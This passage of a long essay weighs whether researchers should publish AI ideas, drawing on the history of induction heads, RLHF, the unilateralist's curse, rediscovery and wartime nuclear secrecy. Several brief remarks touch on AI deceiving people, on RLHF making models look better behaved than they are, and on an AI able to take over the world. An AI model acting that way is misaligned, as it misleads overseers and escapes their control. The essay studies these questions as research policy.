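In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) refined the forgetting mechanism and combined the new layers with attention in a model with 48 billion parameters. The model outperformed one that used full attention and the same training recipe. It also needed up to 75 percent less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

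Such hybrids are now common among models with downloadable weights. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* lists several. In Qwen3-Next, 36 of 48 layers use the Gated DeltaNet design, and Qwen3.5 brought the same ratio into Alibaba's main model family. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* described Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as using a compressed form of ordinary attention instead, but later models from both families switched to hybrids. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and GLM-5.3-Flash also uses linear-attention layers.

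Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. So descendants of these designs have come close to the state of the art. The leading American companies may use such designs too, but they don't publish how their models are built.

### How much interpretability contributed

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* states that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, but the papers support a weaker claim.

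Researchers were already building state space models before the Anthropic work, because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts. Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Gu had helped found the field. Researchers also had another test, associative recall, which separated H3 from its predecessors too, though less sharply. Arora and colleagues trace research on associative recall back to 1969. Much of what made later versions practical, such as algorithms suited to the chips, has nothing to do with induction heads.

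Interpretability research gave model designers a reason to take a toy test seriously. If copying earlier patterns explains most in-context learning, a model that can't copy them will probably be a poor language model. Arora and colleagues write that designers adopted recall tests because of this argument. Without it, someone would probably have noticed the same weakness by comparing errors on real text, as Arora and colleagues did a year after H3. The interpretability work is more likely to have saved some months than several years.

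Even the size of the final gain is uncertain. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, said training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* attributes this figure to several changes, including better data and a sparser network.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the outcome was predictable because Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, and an unfocused search finds whatever is easiest to find, which is mostly useful for capabilities. This person preferred research on the values of AI systems and noted that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than alignment. The reply was that ambitious interpretability aims to understand models fully, so it is unfair to count early applications against it. A broad search may also find problems nobody knew to look for.

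### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is a more direct case, because alignment researchers invented a method that companies could use. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

A person compares two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that

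P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of 2 points, for example, means people are expected to choose A about 88 percent of the time. The system then practises to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, this training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in a similar way.

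RLHF taught models like GPT-3 few new facts. GPT-3 could already do much of what people wanted if they wrote a clever enough prompt, and after RLHF it did so when asked. This capability externality may seem small if we count only new abilities, but it looks much larger if we also count the customers and investors that a usable product attracts.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to get the simplest plausible method working so that researchers could move on to harder ones, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they can't check alone. He thought the effect on capabilities was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product that anyone could easily try. He also argued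 that if nobody had made existing models useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change. He did not claim that all RLHF research is good.

Critics answered that ChatGPT had set off a race among companies and a surge of investment, and that the timing of RLHF mattered even if its development was inevitable. If RLHF brought that surge forward by a year, alignment researchers had a year less to work before it began. Others worried that RLHF makes models look better behaved than they are.

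Christiano's argument that imitation was a close substitute for RLHF is good evidence against a large effect, since OpenAI could have launched a similar product without RLHF. It is weaker evidence against the charge about timing, because RLHF, the chat window and free access all arrived together and nobody can separate their contributions. The later success of reinforcement learning with reasoning models makes the effect even harder to judge. Much of that training rewards answers that a program can check, so it doesn't depend on human preferences, and DeepMind's game-playing systems had already given companies a reason to try reinforcement learning. But RLHF gave companies years of practice at applying reinforcement learning to language models, and if that practice mattered, Christiano's estimate was too low.

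### Attempts to measure the effect

In another LessWrong thread, one commenter argued that people should settle such questions by measuring a model's general abilities and its safety before and after applying a method, to see which improves. The commenter thought transparency research had produced practically no capability externalities and asked for a single example of a decisive influence, and someone offered Hyena.

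*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They ran many language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this score. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlated strongly with capability, as did a test of moral judgement. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, correlated much less. A developer who reports progress on a benchmark that closely tracks capability may only have built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted safety research to aim at goals that can be separated from general capability.

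By contrast, Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning.

Researchers can use these methods to test whether a technique makes a given model more capable, but the methods would have missed most of what people dispute in both cases above. The induction-heads paper changed no model, so a before-and-after comparison would show nothing. Its influence came through other people's designs. RLHF at first lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues had to adjust the training to limit the decline. By this measure, RLHF would have seemed to leave capabilities unchanged or even reduce them, while it was making the product far more attractive.

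### Why the record is hard to read

Tracing credit from paper to paper catches indirect influence, but it is unreliable. Academics have a reason to connect a design to a fashionable discovery, and Gu and Dao connect theirs to both induction heads and much older networks. Company engineers have a reason not to mention what influenced them. The public record would be the same whether an engineer used an idea from a 2021 alignment post to improve a training run, tried the idea and dropped it, or never read the post.

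The published record also leaves out ideas that researchers thought too dangerous to publish. If MIRI and others judged danger even slightly better than chance, the ideas they released were safer on average than the ones they withheld. An absence of harm from published research might mean that their caution worked.

The commenter who doubted H3 acknowledged that a single lasting advance could still matter a great deal. Suppose that one alignment paper in a hundred has a large effect on capabilities. There would then be about a 60 percent chance that none of 50 papers had such an effect, so a researcher who followed all 50 and saw none would have learned little about the danger. If the one paper in a hundred brings powerful AI a year closer, the average is nearly four days per paper, even if the other 99 have no effect.

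Chan's claim therefore holds for the typical paper. The main reason not to extend it to the whole field is RLHF, a single disputed method that may have done more to advance AI capabilities than all the interpretability papers combined.

### What this implies for compression ideas

Other researchers had to take several steps to get from the induction-heads paper to a better model. They turned its description of a circuit into a test, designed a layer that passed the test, made the layer fast on real chips, and then checked whether perplexity fell. A new compression method would start at the last step, so the mostly harmless record of interpretability research is a poor guide to the method's risk. Ordinary machine learning papers are a better comparison because they also aim to improve performance.

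The same history suggests that publishing a problem without its solution can also advance capabilities. H3's designers mainly took a diagnosis and a 30-token test from Anthropic. Arora and colleagues then showed how much a good diagnosis can reveal by tracing most of a performance gap between designs to about one token in sixteen. Someone working on truesight might similarly find that language models waste many bits whenever a familiar thing appears in a new form, and publish a small benchmark to prove it. The benchmark would disclose no algorithm, but it would give designers a score to improve. Ruthenis's public posts describe truesight only informally, so they don't yet provide such a score. An author who wants to post only the problem should check whether the post provides one.

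## Can an idea be held back long enough to matter?

An author who posts neither the method nor the problem still can't prevent someone they told from releasing the idea, or a stranger from thinking of it independently. Secrecy is worth the trouble only if neither happens too soon.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery, without the others' consent. Each member wants what is best overall and publishes if they think it would do more good than harm. If publishing would do more harm than good, most members may see that, but the discovery will still be published if one of them underestimates the harm enough to go ahead.

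Suppose that each of N people independently has a probability p of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people know of a dangerous compression idea and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance of release is about 40 percent. With twenty people it is 64 percent. Conjecture calculated the risk of leaks in the same way, but for people who fail to keep a promise rather than people who release an idea because they sincerely believe they are doing good.

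People who read the same forum and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance would be 5 percent again.

The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimate. Someone about to publish can make a similar allowance by asking whether publishing would still seem wise if everyone else with the same idea had decided against it. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's errors are about as large as the real differences in value between initiatives. Someone acting alone should then go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least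 one standard deviation. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* complains that people often talk as if the curse affected every group, whether or not its members make this kind of allowance. But making it requires guessing how many others have the idea, which someone with an unpublished sketch usually can't know.

Talking to the others could resolve the disagreement, but when an idea is hazardous, the disagreement may be about whether to share it at all. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest that people keep their own opinions and let the group decide what to do. Suppose five people could publish, and publishing is harmful by one standard deviation of their errors. Each has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it. If they act separately, the chance of publication is 58 percent. Letting the tallest person decide, an arbitrary rule the paper uses as an example, lowers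 it to 16 percent, and a majority vote lowers it to 3 percent.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists made such an arrangement, agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. People who can't identify one another can instead imagine a vote and publish only if they think most of the others would approve. An isolated author can do this too, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

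Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, so it may need their advice more. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is less sympathetic, and observes that people on the forums tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

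Both may be right about different groups. An academic department that judges researchers by their publication counts probably releases too much. A group that already treats every new idea as a possible catastrophe is biased toward withholding, and another reason for caution could make that bias worse.

Wentworth replied, more practically, that the curse matters only when many people have an idea, and that such an idea probably can't stay secret for long anyway. That seems right if a hundred people have had the idea, but it is less convincing if only three have. If each of the three has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent, and three people may know one another well enough to vote on whether to release it. It might also be worth keeping an idea secret for two years even if it can't stay secret for ten.

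### How soon someone else finds it

The theory behind Ruthenis's agenda also had several discoverers. In the 1960s Solomonoff, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and the American Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of measuring the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In 1976 Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco independently described practical forms of arithmetic coding. If any one of these people had withheld their work, the field would have lost little time.

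Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and Robert Merton later argued that such cases are the normal pattern. But such lists can't be used to measure how common these cases are, because they leave out discoveries that nobody else was close to making, as well as people who would have made a discovery a year later but read about it first.

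For someone keeping an idea secret, how soon someone else discovers it matters more than how many people do. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in 1838 and still had not published it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory twenty years later. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented what was essentially RSA encryption. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered it independently and made it public in 1977, so the secrecy delayed public knowledge of the idea by only about four years.

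An author can estimate this delay roughly. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that somebody else finds the idea, the average wait for rediscovery is five years. If only half of the people who might find it would publish, the average wait for publication is ten years. An author's secrecy therefore delays publication longer when other researchers are also cautious, and it can achieve almost nothing in a field full of careless competitors.

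Nonlinear's summary of writing on information hazards uses the term "counterfactual rarity" for how few other people have an idea or will soon have it. An idea is likely to be rarer if it takes specialised knowledge, seems counterintuitive, or offers little reward to whoever finds it. A better setting for training language models is likely to be less rare, because the reward is large and every AI company is looking for one. A solution to truesight might be rarer, because few people have framed the problem as Ruthenis does. If so, keeping it secret would gain more time.

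When an idea is not rare, the summary recommends controlling what people do with it instead of controlling the information. For a compression method, that would mean limits on large training runs or on how companies use the resulting models, neither of which an individual researcher can impose. The summary also quotes a warning against publishing just because someone more reckless might do so first. Delay usually matters more, unless the author knows that the other disclosure is imminent.

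### What physicists held back in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice after chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the reaction could sustain itself and might make a bomb possible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and suggested that such results might be kept out of the journals.

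Joliot's group went ahead and reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues then pressed for an agreement to withhold further results. Joliot's group answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. On 22 April the group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later, the physical chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about the prospect of nuclear explosives.

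Joliot's silence alone would not have kept the fact secret. Two teams in New York, one including Szilard and the other Enrico Fermi, had found the neutrons at about the same time, as had the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, but at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

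Secrecy worked better in 1940. American physicists set up a voluntary system in which journals sent papers on uranium to a committee, and authors agreed to delay publication. Everybody in the field already knew the basic idea, so the system protected measurements. Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so suits a reactor, and kept the result private. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but it is a plausible example of a withheld detail that a rival needed.

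The silence was also informative. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals and found that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April urging a Soviet project. The letter may have changed little, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British work.

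Compression research differs in ways that mostly make secrecy harder. The physicists could act through a handful of journals, whereas anyone can post on a forum. They also had a war and a common enemy to persuade them to keep quiet. A country that knew how a bomb worked still needed uranium and enormous factories, while someone with a three-page sketch of a compression method can start testing it the same day on a rented computer. The comparison is closer for a method that works only at great scale, because large AI systems need data centres.

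Flerov's inference would be harder to repeat with AI. He noticed that a field that had been publishing heavily had gone quiet. If one little-known theorist stops posting, nobody will conclude anything, and because MIRI withheld most of its results as a policy, outsiders could infer very little from its silence on a subject. They could infer more if a famous researcher suddenly stopped writing about compression.

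### When machines can read the whole forum

Wentworth relied on obscurity, assuming that readers have little time and that turning theory into working software takes months. When he described this approach in 2022, a commenter pointed out that forum posts end up in the training data of language models, and that an AI system does have time to read everything.

The commenter thought this was usually good, because reading alignment research could make AI systems better at alignment research in particular, though it might also help them deceive people. Another participant thought the influence was very small, because a system capable of taking over the world could think of such ideas itself, and a small amount of text wouldn't change its motives. Someone else asked whether certain texts might make dangerous language models arrive some months sooner. Nobody answered, and the discussion was mostly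 about what a model might absorb in training. By late 2026, companies could also ask a finished model to search for useful ideas and try them.

Suppose a forum has 50,000 posts averaging 4,000 tokens each. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read all of them for $200 and pick out the thousand most promising ideas. As Gao argued, such a list is worth little until someone knows which ideas work, so the cost of testing matters more than the cost of reading.

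OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how far agents have taken over such work at the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed on their own 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Performance also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

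Testing a compression idea might take five tasks of two to four hours, each depending on the one before. If success on each task were independent, an agent working unaided would have had a 0.06 percent chance of completing all five in March and a 2 percent chance in October. If an automatic check could detect failures and the agent had four attempts at each task, the October figure would rise to about 64 percent. This is too optimistic, since an agent that fails once may lack some ability it needs and fail every time. Still, compression is unusually suited to repeated attempts, because the agent can tell at once whether its program has improved by counting bits.

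A company can afford many such tests. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A thousand small tests at $500 each would cost $500,000, about as much as 200 such researchers use in a day. The company would not learn from these tests which methods work in very large models, and if Davidson is right about scale, some good ideas would probably fail them. But the tests would still reduce a thousand untested ideas to a much shorter list.

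### What the mathematics release adds

Agents that can test an idea may still be unable to think of it. The best evidence on this comes from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that it had begun training less than six weeks earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers formed 372 groups. Roughly one problem in eleven therefore led to a published result.

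Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, noted that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the unsuccessful problems took as long as the successful ones, the company used about 32 hours for each success, which is still very little for an open research problem. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. It withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, so ideas produced this quickly still need some checking.

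This is strong evidence that AI can find difficult ideas that people had missed. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the same model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. The model might need only an afternoon to prove a theorem about when two compressors must learn the same abstractions.

But somebody had written down all these problems beforehand. Truesight has no agreed mathematical statement, so a person or the model itself would have to formulate a theorem before the model could prove it. The evidence on whether models can do that formulating is more mixed. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's study complained about the agents' research judgement, and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key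 insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

Academic scientists divide the work in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose a research direction when they were looking for one, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

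Obscurity therefore protects some parts of an idea less than others. A precise question with a checkable answer is now almost as revealing as the answer, since a company can give the question to a model to solve. A vague but original way of looking at a problem is harder for a model to replace. Authors who want to publish a problem but withhold its solution thus have another reason to check how precisely they have stated the problem. But none of these figures directly measures rediscovery. A better test would use a model whose training data ends before some method appeared, and measure how long the model takes to find the method with and without an obscure paper that hints at it.

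### If AI would soon find it anyway

The same evidence can support publishing. If a company's agents would find an idea next month, an author who keeps it secret delays it by only a month and loses the criticism other people might have offered. The company may also keep the rediscovered idea to itself, in which case alignment researchers elsewhere would never learn about it.

Whether to withhold an idea depends on how much sooner others would find it if it were published. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that obscure publication shortens the wait by about 20 percent. By that estimate, withholding an idea that others would otherwise find in ten years would gain two years. If AI agents could find the idea in one year unaided, but in three months after reading an obscure post about it, withholding it would gain only nine months, even though the post would shorten the wait by 75 percent instead of 20.

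Nine months may also matter more than they used to. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. At that rate, the models make as much progress on such tasks in nine months as they used to make in about 17. Alignment researchers could use the time well if AI speeds up their work too, but much of that work has no score for an agent to improve.

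The argument that AI will find an idea anyway is most persuasive for small, measurable improvements. A company's agents can try thousands of changes to a training script, and they are likely to soon find one that saves 3 percent of the bits. Publishing that change would do little harm, but it would also do little good for alignment. The argument is weaker for an unusual theory that nobody has thought to look for. If a method needs several such theories to work, withholding one could still delay it by years.

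OpenAI and Anthropic have already found the same encryption weaknesses independently. If either had said nothing, the other would still have known about them. But the two companies have similar resources and had strong models at the same time, so their experience doesn't show how quickly a smaller developer would catch up.

### What companies keep back, and for how long

AI companies now restrict their own publications, mainly to protect themselves from competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and requiring researchers to persuade several staff members that publication was worthwhile. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety.

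OpenAI released mathematical results but, TechSpot reports, gave outsiders no access to the model that produced them and published summaries of its reasoning for only ten. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying that it needed such tests to develop tools for science. Even without access to the model, every competitor could learn from the release that the approach worked, which is Bostrom's point about demonstrations.

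The gap between the best public closed models and the best models with downloadable weights roughly indicates how long such restrictions protect a company. Raschka put that gap at about three months, half the length of DeepMind's reported embargo, so a competitor could match a model's performance well before the paper explaining it appeared.

But leaked ideas are only one possible reason for such a short gap. Open-weight developers also make their own discoveries, read public research and hire people from other companies. They can train on a closed model's answers, which copies some of its abilities without revealing how it works. A difference in computing power can widen the gap even if both sides know the same methods. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, so their real lead may be longer.

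A company can catch up on benchmarks without using the same idea. If one company improves its data and another improves its network design, they may reach the same score while each keeps its secret. A better measure of how long an idea stays with one company would be the time between that company first using it and another company's model using it, but companies that keep a technique secret don't usually announce when they started using it.
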